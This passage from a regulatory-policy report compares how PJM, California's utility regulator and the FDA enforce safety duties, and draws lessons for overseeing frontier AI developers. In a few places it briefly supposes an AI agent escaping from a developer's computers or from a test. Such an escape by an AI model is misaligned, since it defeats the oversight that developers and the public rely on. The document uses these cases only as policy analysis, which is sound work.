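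The charges may partly explain the drop in equipment failures, since owners had just seen what a failure could cost. But the new standards and PJM's own tests before freezing weather probably helped too, and these figures can't be used to separate the effects. In September 2026, FERC and NERC reviewed the winter across the country and credited better preparation, earlier scheduling and federal emergency orders. NERC's president, Jim Robb, added that several problems had brought the system "close to the edge".

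Romero Luna wants PJM to set minimum requirements for any plant it pays to be available. At present, PJM can pay a plant that cannot start below 10°F (−12°C) or one that keeps only 24 hours of fuel. In a 2025 survey, owners reported that plants totaling about 9,000 megawatts could not start reliably between 10°F and 20°F. During Fern, some oil-burning plants ran less to save fuel, and Romero Luna argues that failing to stock up beforehand is not a valid excuse. PJM's charges should have made such plants improve or leave the scheme, but some owners evidently preferred to take the payments and accept the risk.

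### Can a regulator ignore preparation and punish results?

The case for punishing results is that they show what an inspector cannot see. PJM doesn't have to decide whether a plant's insulation is thick enough. The owner, who knows the plant best, can choose between heaters, insulation and a second fuel, and a meter shows whether the choice worked. Texas has to pay inspectors to judge thousands of different sites, and they have hardly judged the gas sites. But a penalty on results deters poor preparation only if failures are frequent enough for managers to care about them, the enforcer can attribute them to a firm, and the firm can afford to pay.

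At $3,000 per megawatt-hour, a 300-megawatt plant that fails completely for 24 hours owes $21.6 million. If such an emergency happens once every eight years, the expected charge is $2.7 million a year, and $1 million of winterising pays for itself within five months. If it happens once a century, the expected charge is $216,000 a year and the work takes almost five years to pay for itself, by which time the manager who approved it may have left. PJM could correct for rarity by raising the charge, but its plants could barely afford the existing one after Winter Storm Elliott.

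The meter measures how much power a plant failed to deliver, but not whose fault it was. A fully winterised plant may still stop because a gas well froze 500 miles away. PJM charges the plant anyway, which makes sense if its owner can store oil or pay more for a guaranteed gas supply. Plant owners have more control over their fuel than refiners had over the supply of cellulosic fuel. But the well's owner pays nothing unless the plant's contract passes the charge on, and the owner of a small well may not be able to pay much.

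A catastrophe that an AI model helped to cause would probably fail the first and third tests, and might fail the second. Suppose a careful developer has a 1% chance of causing one each year, and a careless developer 2%. The careful developer then has a 90% chance of causing none in ten years, and the careless one 82%, so a regulator that looked only at results would usually see no difference between them. By contrast, PJM got readings from hundreds of plants in one winter storm.

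How easily harm could be traced to a developer would depend on the incident. If a model escaped from a developer's own computers, the developer's records might show what had happened. If terrorists made a weapon using a textbook, a model they had downloaded and advice from three companies' models, a court might never establish which of these had mattered.

Suppose that skipping $50 million of safety tests raises the chance of a $100 billion disaster, about what Winter Storm Uri cost Texas, by a tenth of a percentage point. A developer that had to pay for all the damage would run the tests, because they would save it an expected $100 million. A developer with only $20 billion would skip them, because it is judgment-proof for damage beyond what it can pay, and the tests would save it only an expected $20 million. PJM's cap on losses has a similar effect on a power plant, although PJM excuses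 the plant from further losses on purpose.

A regulator could instead penalise smaller, more frequent failures, such as an AI agent escaping from a test without hurting anyone. But the regulator would usually have to learn of the escape from the developer, whereas PJM can read a plant's meter. Small failures are also a poor guide to large ones if the causes differ. Fewer instruments froze in Texas with each moderate cold spell, but then in a single week the state lost gas supplies and power plants and came close to losing its whole grid.

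PJM now tests power plants before winter, which can reveal faults without waiting for an emergency. A plant that will not start on a chilly day in November is unlikely to start in a blizzard, and testing in November gives the owner time to repair it. But a plant can pass the test and still have no fuel in January if a storm later freezes the gas wells.

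## Pacific Gas and Electric: safety work funded but not done

Customers of a California gas utility pay for its safety work in advance, whereas Texas power plant owners pay for winter preparation themselves. Every few years the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) reviews a utility's plans and sets rates that should cover its costs plus a fair profit. The utility may move money between projects as its needs change. If it skips a pipe inspection, it can keep the money, and nobody in the street above can tell that the inspection wasn't done.

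Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) serves about 15 million people in northern and central California. On the evening of 9 September 2010, one of its gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco. The explosion and fire killed eight people, injured 58 and destroyed 38 homes. PG&E took 95 minutes to stop the flow of gas.

### What the explosion exposed

*Pacific Gas and Electric Company Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline Rupture and Fire* (2011), the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, traces the rupture to a short piece of pipe that PG&E installed in 1956 with a partly welded seam. The flaw was visible at the time. A pressure test would probably have revealed it, but state and federal rules exempted old pipelines from testing.

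PG&E had chosen an inspection method that could not find bad seams. Under federal rules, an operator had to treat old manufacturing defects as a high risk if the pressure rose above its maximum for the previous five years. According to CPUC (2015), the commission's penalty decision, PG&E deliberately raised the pressure every five years to keep that maximum high. It did this to avoid testing the line, even though the added pressure strained a pipe of unknown strength.

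PG&E had also lost many of the records that would have shown which pipes were weak. Federal investigators found inaccurate records after a gas leak in 1981, a consultant warned the company about missing data in 1984 and 1986, and its own records coordinator did so in 1992. After the explosion, PG&E had to start verifying the records for more than 1,800 miles of pipeline, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2011), a letter to the company's president. In the letter, the NTSB called PG&E's reviews of its own safety programme superficial.

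The state's inspectors had audited PG&E several times and approved its general practices, and PG&E later cited those audits and approvals in its defence. The federal investigators listed the CPUC's failure to notice the weak safety programme among the causes of the accident. Neither the company nor the regulator had a useful way to measure whether the programme was working.

### Measuring the shortfall

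At first the regulator, CPUC, did not think PG&E had underspent. In May 2011 it told a member of Congress that the company had spent more on pipeline safety than CPUC had authorised (CPUC 2011). Brattle's *Analysis of Actual Pipeline Expenditures*, the consultancy's account of its work on the case, also reports that spending over 12 years equalled or exceeded the authorised amounts.

Overland Consulting, which the commission's staff hired as auditors, disagreed. The commission eventually accepted that between 1999 and 2010 PG&E's gas transmission business took in at least $435 million more than it needed to earn its authorised profit, while cutting safety work. In a separate audit of the small pipes that serve homes, Overland found that PG&E had not used $50 million meant for improvements (Insurance Journal, 2013). The auditors could not say exactly where that money went (Claims Journal,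 2013), and PG&E disputed some of their findings.

Spending is a poor measure of safety work, because a company can exceed its total budget on expensive repairs and still skip inspections. The $435 million is not a direct measure either, since revenue can also rise when a company sells more. The number of miles of pipe replaced is harder to dispute. In 1985 PG&E began a 20-year programme to replace old pipes, but in the late 1990s it switched to choosing which pipes to replace based on risk. Between 2000 and 2010 it replaced 25 miles of transmission pipe, instead of 165, in the places where an explosion would do the most harm. Choosing by risk can be a sensible way to replace fewer pipes, but only if the company knows what pipes it has.

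The commission also found 2,425 violations. Because many had lasted for decades and each day counted separately, the total came to 18.4 million days. At the statutory rates, the fine could have been between $9.2 billion and $254 billion, while PG&E's market value was about $16 billion. About 98% of the days came from PG&E's failure to reclassify pipes as more people moved nearby, and only 0.2% came from the investigation of the explosion. A daily penalty can thus produce a very large total that barely reflects which failures mattered most. The commission instead asked how much PG&E could pay without harming its customers, and accepted Overland's estimate of $2.25 billion.

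### The $1.6 billion penalty

In April 2015 the commission imposed a penalty of $1.6 billion, all of it at shareholders' expense.

| Part of the penalty | Amount | Who receives the money or the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Future pipeline safety work | $850 million | Customers, who would otherwise have paid for the work |
| Refund through gas bills | $400 million | Gas customers |
| Fine | $300 million | The state's general budget |
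| More than 75 other remedies, including audits and better records | About $50 million | Customers and the regulator |

The refund roughly matched the excess revenue. With costs that the commission had already made shareholders bear, the total exceeded $2.2 billion.

Even this total might not have deterred the underspending. If PG&E's managers had known in 1999 that they could gain $435 million and might later lose $2.2 billion, they would have expected cutting safety work to be profitable on average if they thought the chance of being caught was below about 20%. They had reason to think it was, since inspectors had approved their practices and the pipe had held since 1956. The threshold may differ, because some of the $435 million may not have come from cutting safety work and the company's reputation also suffered.

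#### Ordering the work instead of fining

The administrative law judges had proposed a $950 million fine but no shareholder-funded safety work. The commission's president, Michael Picker, objected that money sent to the state's general budget would not make pipes safer or reduce what customers had to pay for repairs. PG&E also preferred to spend the money on its pipes.

A utility normally recovers the cost of a new pipeline from its customers over the life of the pipe, plus a profit. The order bars PG&E from recovering the cost of the pipelines that count towards the $850 million, or earning a profit on them. If PG&E spends $100 million on such a pipeline, its shareholders lose about as much as they would from a $100 million fine, but the money goes into a pipeline for its customers.

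Tax deductions somewhat reduce what the order costs shareholders. The Utility Reform Network, a consumer group, estimated that $1 billion of costs that PG&E could not recover from customers would cost it about $744 million after tax, because the company could deduct them. At that rate, the $850 million of work would cost about $630 million. A fine paid to the state is usually not deductible. The commission declined to adjust for tax, partly because it wanted to avoid more litigation.

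The commission took several steps to stop PG&E from relabelling other work to satisfy the order. Work counted only if the commission would otherwise have let PG&E charge customers for it, so the company could not claim credit for projects it had already decided to pay for itself. According to CPUC's *Decision Regarding $850 Million Penalty Allocation for Pacific Gas and Electric Company* (2016), a judge's proposed ruling, 81% of the money had to go on lasting investments and the rest on costs such as inspections. PG&E removed one category from its own list after deciding that most of the work concerned compressors, not pipelines. Each year it had to report the work it had done, such as which pipe segments it had replaced, to an auditor chosen by the commission's staff and paid by PG&E's shareholders. Money left over from one project stayed in the account for another.

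Under these rules, only work that customers would otherwise have funded could count, so the order mainly changed who paid for safety work that was already due. It made the pipes safer only to the extent that PG&E would otherwise have skipped the work again, or that the commission approved more of it because customers did not have to pay.

An order to do missing work is also a weak deterrent on its own, so the commission needed the fine as well. The British installers had little to fear when they only had to repair the faulty walls that inspectors found. Late work is still useful on a pipe that will stay in the ground for another 50 years, but a late test of an AI model is much less useful if its developer has already replaced the model.

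San Bruno's mayor praised the size of the penalty but complained that the commission had not created an independent panel to watch PG&E, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California regulators fine PG&E a record $1.6 billion in San Bruno blast* (2015). A criminal court eventually appointed a monitor.

### The criminal case

Federal prosecutors charged PG&E with breaking pipeline safety laws and obstructing the accident investigation. They said the company deliberately misclassified pipelines so it could use a cheaper test. PG&E replied that its engineers did not think the pipes were dangerous and had struggled with ambiguous regulations. In August 2016 a jury convicted the company of obstruction and five of 11 safety charges (Claims Journal, 2017).

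While the jury was deliberating, prosecutors dropped a claim that could have led to a $562 million fine, and the maximum fell to about $6 million. They did not explain why. The claim relied on a federal law that allows a fine of twice what an offender gained or twice what its victims lost. *U.S. Drops $562 Million Alternative Fines Act Allegation Against PG&E*, a note by the law firm Bracewell, explains that the judge had already ruled out the victims' losses because proving them would be too complicated. Prosecutors therefore needed to use PG&E's gain, which they estimated at $281 million. That was the company's own estimate of what it would cost to comply after the explosion, according to SEJ, a society of environmental journalists.

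According to Insurance Journal (2016), proving the gain would have required a second phase of the trial. The commission could choose a refund within a broad range and explain why it seemed fair, but prosecutors would have had to prove to a jury how much PG&E had saved. Fines tied to the gain are therefore hard to impose for duties whose shortfall is hard to measure. Even if prosecutors could always prove the gain, a fine of twice that amount would deter a firm only if it expected to be convicted more than half the time.

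In January 2017 the judge fined PG&E $3 million, about 1% of the alleged savings. KQED's *PG&E Sentenced to $3 Million Fine, Court-Appointed Oversight* reports that the fine and the five years of probation were the maximum allowed. The judge also ordered 10,000 hours of community service, television commercials about the crimes and an independent monitor for the gas pipelines (Los Angeles Times' *PG&E must run TV commercials about its pipeline safety crimes, judge rules* (2017)). The monitor was probably more useful than the fine, because it gave the court someone inside the company to look for skipped work before another accident.

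### Falsified records on underground pipes

When someone in California reports that they plan to dig, PG&E normally has two working days to find and mark any of its pipes or cables nearby. PG&E keeps its own record of each request, and from 2012 to 2017 its staff falsified these records to hide late work. As a result, the records were not a reliable count of missed deadlines, which should be easy to count.

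The company had too few people to mark everything on time but pressured staff to finish anyway. The commission's investigators said that supervisors commonly knew about the false data, according to Claims Journal's *California Alleges PG&E Falsified Pipeline Safety Records* (2018). KQED reports that PG&E failed to count tens of thousands of late jobs each year between 2012 and 2016. The commission linked failures in the system to 67 cases in which crews struck underground lines, according to ABC10. The strict deadline improved the reported figures even though the company still had too few workers, as can happen when a company rewards staff for a number they report themselves.

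PG&E and the commission's enforcement staff agreed on a penalty of $65 million. In January 2020 a judge at the commission raised it to $110 million, because the original sum was too low for "the number, duration and severity of the violations" (Utility Dive). Of the new total, $66 million was for improvements and oversight and $44 million was for the state (CPUC 2020). If PG&E hid at least 20,000 late jobs a year for five years, the penalty was no more than $1,100 per job.

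In 2011, a judge considering an earlier PG&E explosion, which killed one person in Rancho Cordova in 2008, predicted that a possible penalty of $97 million would deter similar incidents. PG&E paid $38 million. The falsification began in 2012, while the company was under investigation over San Bruno, and continued after both the $1.6 billion penalty and the criminal conviction. The penalties may have deterred other misconduct, but they did not stop supervisors in the same gas business from tolerating false safety records.

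### Wildfires and the six steps

PG&E filed for bankruptcy in 2019 after its equipment was linked to several catastrophic wildfires, including the 2018 Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. So even one of the country's largest utilities could be judgment-proof. Both the bankruptcy court and the regulator had to approve the settlement over the falsified records.

In May 2020, the commission approved PG&E's plan to leave bankruptcy, on condition that the company accept a new six-step system of oversight. CPUC's *Enhanced Oversight and Enforcement of PG&E* explains that certain events, such as too little progress on safety measures, trigger each step.

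| Step | Main consequence for PG&E |
|---|---|
| 1 | It must write a plan to correct the problem and report on its progress |
| 2 | The commission supervises its management more closely |
| 3 | The commission may appoint an independent monitor |
| 4 | A restructuring officer joins its management |
| 5 | A receiver takes control of the company |
| 6 | The commission reviews its operating licence and may revoke it |

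The commission has used only the first step. In April 2021 it voted unanimously to place PG&E there because the company had not given priority to clearing trees near its most dangerous power lines, Courthouse News reports. A total of miles cleared could have hidden this failure, since it counts a mile of safe line the same as a mile of dangerous line. In August 2021 the commission's president asked staff to consider moving PG&E further up, but the company never went past the first step. The commission released PG&E in December 2022, after the company had completed the required corrections.

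Three months before that release, the Mosquito Fire burned nearly 77,000 acres and destroyed 78 structures. PG&E later agreed to pay $22 million over the fire, including $1 million for an outside review of the team that assesses its transmission line inspections (CPUC). The first step concerned trees near power lines, so PG&E could complete it even if other parts of its safety work were weak.

#### Would California take away the licence?

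The regulators hoped that the process would never reach a decision on revocation, according to Utility Dive (2021). Millions of people need PG&E's gas and electricity every day, and no competitor has a second network ready. To revoke the licence, the state would have to find another company or a public body to run the same pipes and wires, probably with most of the same workers. It would probably also have to pay the shareholders for the network, so they would lose less than the whole value of the company, while the new owner took on the risk of the next wildfire. PG&E's managers can work this out too, so they are unlikely to worry much about revocation, the sixth step of the process.

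The middle steps are more believable because a monitor does not interrupt anyone's gas supply, and a receiver can replace the managers while the engineers keep working. Managers who would never expect the state to close PG&E might still fear losing their jobs. So a regulator that wants a believable last resort for an essential company needs powers that hurt the people in charge more than the customers. An AI regulator may need total closure less often, because if it used emergency powers to withdraw a model, customers could usually switch to a competitor's.

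But PG&E's managers, like the parents in the day-care study, could learn from repeated mild responses that nothing worse is coming. PG&E did make the corrections at the first step, but this fits either view, since it might have feared the next step or found this one easy to complete.

### Has PG&E improved?

PG&E has had no gas explosion on the scale of San Bruno since 2010, but the defective pipe there lasted 54 years before it failed, so 16 years without another such explosion are weak evidence of improved safety. PG&E (2024) reports completing a federal recommendation to establish safe maximum pressures for pipelines in populated areas, 13 years after investigators made it. This is better evidence because it concerns a specific weakness that the explosion exposed. The company also reports fewer injuries among its workers, but injury figures are a poor measure of the risk that a pipe will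 burst. PG&E's *2026 Gas Safety Plan* (2026) claims "meaningful progress". The commission, which has less reason to present PG&E favorably, concluded in 2022 that PG&E's tree clearing had improved.

The repeat offences are better documented. Besides the falsified records and the Mosquito Fire, the commission penalised PG&E $125 million for the 2019 Kincade Fire, which burned more than 77,000 acres. PG&E had to pay $40 million to the state and spend $85 million removing abandoned power lines, a cost it could not pass on to customers (CPUC). Most of the later disasters came from power lines, not gas pipes, so the San Bruno penalty may have improved PG&E's gas operations while managers neglected its electric ones. We cannot tell from PG&E's history alone whether this happened, or whether escalating penalties work in general, which would require comparing many firms.

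Regulators now look for unspent safety money before an accident happens. The commission's staff began reporting on how PG&E used the safety funds approved in 2014, and planned similar reports for the other large energy utilities (CPUC). The state's wildfire safety office published an audit comparing PG&E's wildfire spending in 2019 and 2020 with its approved budgets (Energy Safety 2021). Such comparisons can reveal money that went elsewhere, but accountants can disagree for a long time about whether a company underspent, as they did over San Bruno. Lists of the pipes replaced and the lines inspected, which the auditors of the $850 million received, are much harder to dispute.

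## Medicines: promised studies and unreported trial results

California could hardly threaten to close PG&E, because its customers had no other supplier. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has more power over the maker of a new medicine, because the company cannot sell the medicine until FDA approves it. Withdrawing the medicine is much harder once doctors are prescribing it. FDA enforces several duties to carry out studies or publish their results, some due before approval and others years later.

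### Fines for unpublished results

In the early 2000s the public learned that the drug company SmithKline Beecham had concealed trial results for paroxetine, an antidepressant. The results showed that the drug did not help adolescents and increased suicidal thoughts, according to The Good Men Project's *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency*, a reprint from the magazine Undark. A 2007 law now requires a trial's sponsor (the company, university, hospital or researcher responsible for it) to post summary results on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov, usually within a year of completion. The law covers trials that test FDA-regulated products and have a connection to the United States, except those in the earliest phase.

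A sponsor that breaks this rule can owe up to $10,000 for all the violations in one proceeding, according to *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*, a note by the law firm McDermott. If the sponsor has not posted the results 30 days after a formal notice from the FDA, it can owe a further $10,000 or so for each day it is late. A year of these daily penalties would come to about $3.65 million.

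DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked the 4,209 trials that were due to report by September 2019. Sponsors had reported results for 63.8% of them, and for 40.9% on time. Drug companies did better than universities and hospitals, and sponsors with many trials did far better than those with few. Companies hiding unfavorable findings were therefore probably not the main reason results were missing. A large company can employ people to file reports, whereas a university researcher gains little by writing up a failed trial and may have moved to another laboratory.

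Compliance is still poor. In April 2026 FDA announced that 29.6% of the trials highly likely to fall under the law had no results on the website. The campaign group TranspariMED reports in *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial* that an independent tracker puts the missing share at 21.5%. Both figures are lower than the 36% missing in 2019, but sponsors may not have become more punctual. The first results under the detailed rules were due only in January 2018, so late sponsors have now had many more years to catch up.

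By April 2026, FDA had sent 232 preliminary notices over 13 years, and eight formal ones since 2021, to trial sponsors that had not reported results (Fierce Biotech, *FDA urges clinical trial sponsors to report the results of their studies*). It sent two more formal notices in October, to the companies Duchesnay and Addex (Russo 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). As of November 2026, it had never fined anyone for failing to report results.

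The independent tracker estimates that FDA could have collected more than $120 billion in fines. In January 2020 DeVito put the figure at just over $4 billion, according to The Transmitter's *Sponsors of clinical trials may report data late or never*. FDA has given up less than these totals, because the daily fine starts only after a formal notice, which hardly any sponsor has received. A sponsor can miss the deadline, ignore the preliminary notice and post its results within 30 days of the formal one without owing the daily fine. The cancer drug company Acceleron published its results behind a paywall in 2019 but added them to the website only after FDA threatened a fine in 2021, according to TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results*.

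Ten formal notices for about 3,000 trials with apparently missing results is one notice per 300 trials. If every sponsor that received a notice ignored it for a year and paid the full daily rate, the expected penalty for a missing result would still be only about $12,000. A sponsor can avoid even that by responding to the notice.

### Why FDA has not fined anyone

Violations of the duty to report trial results are hard to count because the website shows which trials lack results but doesn't reliably show whether the law applies to them. In a letter to campaigners who had asked for at least 250 preliminary notices a year, FDA (2024) explained that its staff must check confidential documents by hand for each trial. Uncertainty about which trials the law covers partly explains the gap between FDA's estimate of missing results and the tracker's. A legislature could make such a duty much easier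 to enforce by requiring every sponsor to declare, when it registers a trial, whether the law applies.

Imposing a fine also takes FDA a lot of work. It has to gather evidence, choose witnesses and prove its case before an administrative law judge. The sponsor can appeal to a board in the health department and then to a federal court. If the sponsor has corrected the violation in time, FDA can win only about $10,000. MedPath's *FDA Increases Scrutiny on Clinical Trial Data Reporting* adds that a recent Supreme Court decision, *SEC v. Jarkesy*, may limit FDA's power to impose fines through its own hearings. The court held in that case that a party accused of securities fraud had a right to a jury.

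FDA prefers to spend its limited staff time where it expects the greatest and most direct benefit to public health, such as on reports from inspections of trials. It also noted that companies applying for approval give it much fuller data than the website shows. This is a reasonable argument about FDA's own decisions, but it does not help a doctor or researcher who needs the results of a trial that never led to an application.

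FDA probably also held back because of the kinds of sponsors that received formal notices, though it did not mention this reason. The first eight were five companies, a foundation and two individual doctors, and FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* lists no fines for any of them. A fine of $10,000 a day would ruin most doctors within months, so FDA may be as reluctant to impose it as Becker's juries were to convict. FDA has also closed some cases because the company no longer existed.

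On 30 March 2026 FDA tried a less laborious approach and emailed more than 2,200 sponsors about over 3,000 trials. It had not first established that each sponsor had broken the law, and left them to check. TranspariMED, which had suggested the approach, expected it to produce hundreds of missing results. Other campaigners were less impressed, and Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania wanted FDA to "drop the hammer" and impose fines. DeVito welcomed the emails but feared they would be a one-off. Most sponsors probably learned from them that FDA had noticed their missing results. If FDA sent such emails automatically on the day after each deadline, sponsors could no longer assume that missing results would go unnoticed.

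### Studies in children

Doctors used to prescribe children many medicines that companies had tested only in adults. The Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003 requires companies to study a medicine in children when they seek approval for a new medicine or for a new use, dose or form of an old one. The Act generally exempts medicines for rare diseases, which have made up about half of new medicines in recent years.

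FDA can waive the studies completely on any of these grounds:

- They would be impossible or highly impracticable, for example because too few children have the disease.
- Strong evidence suggests that the medicine would be unsafe or ineffective in children.
- The medicine offers children no meaningful benefit over existing treatments, and few of them are likely to use it.

FDA can also waive studies for one age group if the company has tried and failed to make a suitable form, such as a syrup for babies. FDA then publishes the company's explanation. If it grants a waiver because the medicine would be dangerous or useless for children, the label must carry a warning for doctors. The public therefore gets some information in place of the missing study, which it does not get from the exemptions for small refineries.

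A deferral postpones the paediatric studies until after approval. FDA can grant one if the medicine is ready for adults before they are complete, if it would be safer to collect more adult data first, or for another appropriate reason. The company must propose a timetable and report its progress every year. Deferrals can spare adults a wait for the medicine and keep children out of trials of a drug that may turn out to harm adults.

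FDA routinely defers studies, and companies often finish them very late. Thomas Hwang and colleagues (*JAMA Pediatrics*, 2019) followed 222 paediatric studies that FDA had required for 114 new drugs and new uses approved between 2007 and 2014. After a median of almost seven years, companies had completed only 34% of them. The share of the 114 labels with information for children had risen from 16% at approval to 41%, so for most of these medicines doctors were still guessing the right dose for children. Some of the unfinished studies were not yet due, and recruiting sick children can be difficult.

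A company that expects to miss its deadline can ask for an extension. If it misses the deadline without one, FDA sends a non-compliance letter, gives the company 45 days to reply, and publishes the letter and the reply. For most of the Act's history, FDA could do little else, because the law did not allow fines for a late paediatric study. FDA still cannot withdraw a medicine because its study is late, since that would also take it away from the adults who use it. In early 2026 Congress made penalties possible for companies that fail to show due diligence.

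The letters at least make companies explain publicly why they are late. Readers can see whether a company could not find enough patients or had hardly started looking, and a competitor that finished on time can point this out. It is hard to tell whether the letters speed up the studies. FDA is supposed to send one to every company that misses its deadline without an extension, so there is no similar group of late companies without letters to compare against. A company can also respond by proposing another date.

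A separate law gives companies a stronger reason to study some medicines in children. They get six more months without generic competition if they carry out paediatric studies that FDA has requested in writing. For a drug with sales of $1 billion a year, this protects about $500 million of sales. A company that doesn't finish before its existing protection runs out loses the reward, so FDA does not need to enforce a deadline. But the extra six months are worth little for a medicine that sells badly, however useful the study would be to children.

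### Drugs sold before their benefit is confirmed

FDA can grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious disease on early evidence, such as shrinking tumours, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to test whether the drug benefits patients. If the trial fails, or the company does not pursue it with due diligence, FDA can withdraw the approval.

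After approval the company has a reason to go slowly. Success in the trial would let it keep selling a drug that it is already selling, while failure could end the sales. Suppose the drug earns $200 million a year, and the trial has a 30% chance of showing that it does not work. Each year of delay is then worth an average of

0.3 × $200 million = $60 million

to the company. The weaker the drug, the more the company gains by delaying. Recruitment also becomes harder after approval, because patients who can get the drug from their doctor have little reason to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo.

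In September 2022 the health department's inspector general reported that companies had not finished confirmatory trials for 104 of the 278 applications that had received accelerated approval from FDA. For 35 of the 104, at least one trial was past its original completion date. Over four years, the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid had spent more than $18 billion on drugs with overdue trials. A year after approval, some companies had not written a final trial plan or enrolled a patient, according to *New Draft Guidance From FDA Explains When an Accelerated Approval Trial Is*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

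Drugs with ordinary approval can have the same problem, because FDA often requires further safety studies of them too. In 2021 it approved Tavneos, a treatment for rare autoimmune diseases, although its own experts had objected that there was too little safety data. The company was supposed to study 300 patients but had enrolled only 21 by the autumn of 2025, according to *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026). FDA has meanwhile identified dozens of cases of liver damage with a probable or possible link to the drug, which is the risk the study was meant to investigate.

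Companies eventually finish most of the studies they promise. In July 2026 RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* described research in *JAMA Network Open* which found that companies had completed the studies for nearly nine in ten drugs approved with such requirements or commitments. This is a good reason not to dismiss the whole system, but a study finished five years late still counts as complete, and patients have taken the drug without its results in the meantime.

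#### Makena

The FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, in February 2011. In a trial of 463 women who had already had one premature baby, those who took the drug were less likely to give birth before 37 weeks. The confirmatory trial had to test whether the babies were healthier.

That trial began in 2009 and did not finish until 2018. American women could get the drug without joining the trial, so most of the 1,708 participants came from Russia and Ukraine. In results published in 2019, 11.0% of the women on Makena gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% of those on a placebo, and the babies in the Makena group were no healthier. The drug's makers argued that the women in the trial had been at lower risk than the American patients who most needed it. Supporters also worried that withdrawing the drug would leave high-risk women with no approved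 treatment.

FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing Makena in October 2020. The company, by then Covis Pharma, asked for a hearing, which was held two years later, and FDA withdrew the drug in April 2023. Makena had been on sale for 12 years, four of them after a large trial had found no benefit. FDA had the strongest power available over a medicine, but the company could keep selling while it contested the withdrawal. Delay can also make a trial less convincing. The company had to recruit abroad, so it could plausibly claim that the result did not apply to its American patients.

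### Trials before approval

In December 2022 Congress gave FDA explicit authority to require a confirmatory trial to be under way before accelerated approval, or within a set time afterwards. FDA can also set enrolment targets and other milestones as conditions, according to RAPS, a society for people who work in regulation. The law also sped up the procedure for withdrawing a drug. As Pink Sheet's *A Greater Power* points out, the law says FDA "may" rather than "must" require an early start, so the agency can still make exceptions.

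In March 2024 FDA refused to approve odronextamab, a cancer drug from Regeneron, because its confirmatory trials were not far enough along. Regeneron was still working out the dose and had not begun enrolling patients for the part testing the drug's benefit, according to Premier Research's *Accelerated approval and confirmatory trials*. A Regeneron executive complained that nobody knew what "well underway" meant (BioSpace's *When Are Confirmatory Trials 'Underway'?*). But within a year the company had enrolled enough patients in one of the trials to apply again for one type of lymphoma, so it evidently understood what to do. None of the fines for late research described above has had such a clear effect. However, this is a single case, and the drug already had competitors, so FDA could refuse it without leaving patients untreated.

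In draft guidance in January 2025, FDA said it would consider a confirmatory trial under way if enrolment had begun, the planned completion date was reasonable, and the company's progress and plans gave enough assurance that the trial would finish on time. Starting early would not be enough, since Makena's trial had started more than a year before approval. According to Law360's *Takeaways From FDA's Updated Confirmatory Trial Guidance*, FDA therefore wants enrolment completed before approval where recruiting patients afterwards would be particularly hard.

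This approach reverses the financial incentive. If the drug in the earlier example would earn $200 million a year, each month without approval costs the company almost $17 million, while a fine of $10,000 a day costs about $300,000 a month. FDA doesn't have to find a violation either, because the company must bring it the evidence. But once the drug is on sale, the company again gains $60 million from each year of delay. Requiring full enrolment before approval therefore leaves the company far less of the trial to postpone than requiring only that the trial has begun, which prevents delay only up to the first patient.

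| Duty | What the company risks | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Post trial results | About $10,000 a day, starting 30 days after a formal notice | Ten formal notices, no fines; 20% to 30% of results missing |
| Study a medicine in children | A public letter; since 2026, possible penalties | 34% of 222 studies complete after almost seven years |
| Finish a confirmatory trial after approval | Withdrawal of the drug | 35 applications with overdue trials in 2022; Makena on sale for four years after its trial failed |
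| Start a confirmatory trial before approval | No sales until FDA is satisfied | Regeneron enrolled patients and reapplied within a year |

The penalties can't be ranked fairly from the table because the duties differ in difficulty. Posting a summary of a finished trial takes a few days of work, while a trial in sick children can take years. This makes it more striking that sponsors neglected the first duty, the easiest, when nobody enforced it.

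#### The cost of waiting

Delays before approval can harm patients. If a drug would save 1,000 lives a year and FDA holds it back for six months until the trial has enough participants, 500 people die who could have lived. If the drug does not work, the delay spares patients its side effects and cost. FDA cannot know in advance whether a drug works, but it has good reason to accept more uncertainty when a disease is fatal and has no other treatment. The choice is harder for rare diseases, because full enrolment might take several years. The word "may" in the 2022 law lets FDA decide case by case, but it also gives companies a reason to lobby.

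None of the three American frontier AI laws makes a model's release depend on safety tests. New York and Illinois could change this through the disclosure statement that a large developer needs to operate. They could require it to include evidence that an outside body has confirmed certain tests. A developer in a hurry to release a model would then have a strong reason to finish them. Delaying a model would usually do less harm than delaying a medicine, since few people would die for lack of a new model while an older one was available. But a developer can use a model internally without releasing it, so the rule would also have to cover internal use of models above some level of capability.

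The regulator would still have to judge how good the tests were. FDA has decades of experience judging trial designs, and it usually agrees in advance on what a trial must measure. Even so, Makena's confirmatory trial ended in a dispute about whether it had enrolled the right women. AI developers and regulators agree much less about what makes a good test, and a developer losing millions of dollars a day will be tempted to choose the quickest one that an official will accept. An understaffed regulator would delay careful developers as well as careless ones, and the pressure to approve models without reading the evidence would grow as the backlog grew.

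## Experiments on auditors, escalating scrutiny and publicity

The FDA can keep a medicine off the market until it has seen the trial results, but it relies on the company to supply them. Many regulators likewise depend on evidence from the firms they regulate, or from auditors those firms have hired. Economists have tested several ways to make this evidence more accurate and reduce hidden violations. Most of this research concerns pollution, because researchers can measure it themselves and compare their measurements with what firms reported.

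### Auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its dirtier factories to hire an environmental auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the air and waste water, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. Auditors needed a certificate, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose the certificate for a false report. But the plant chose and paid the auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, although proper measurements at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so some auditors evidently skipped some measurements.

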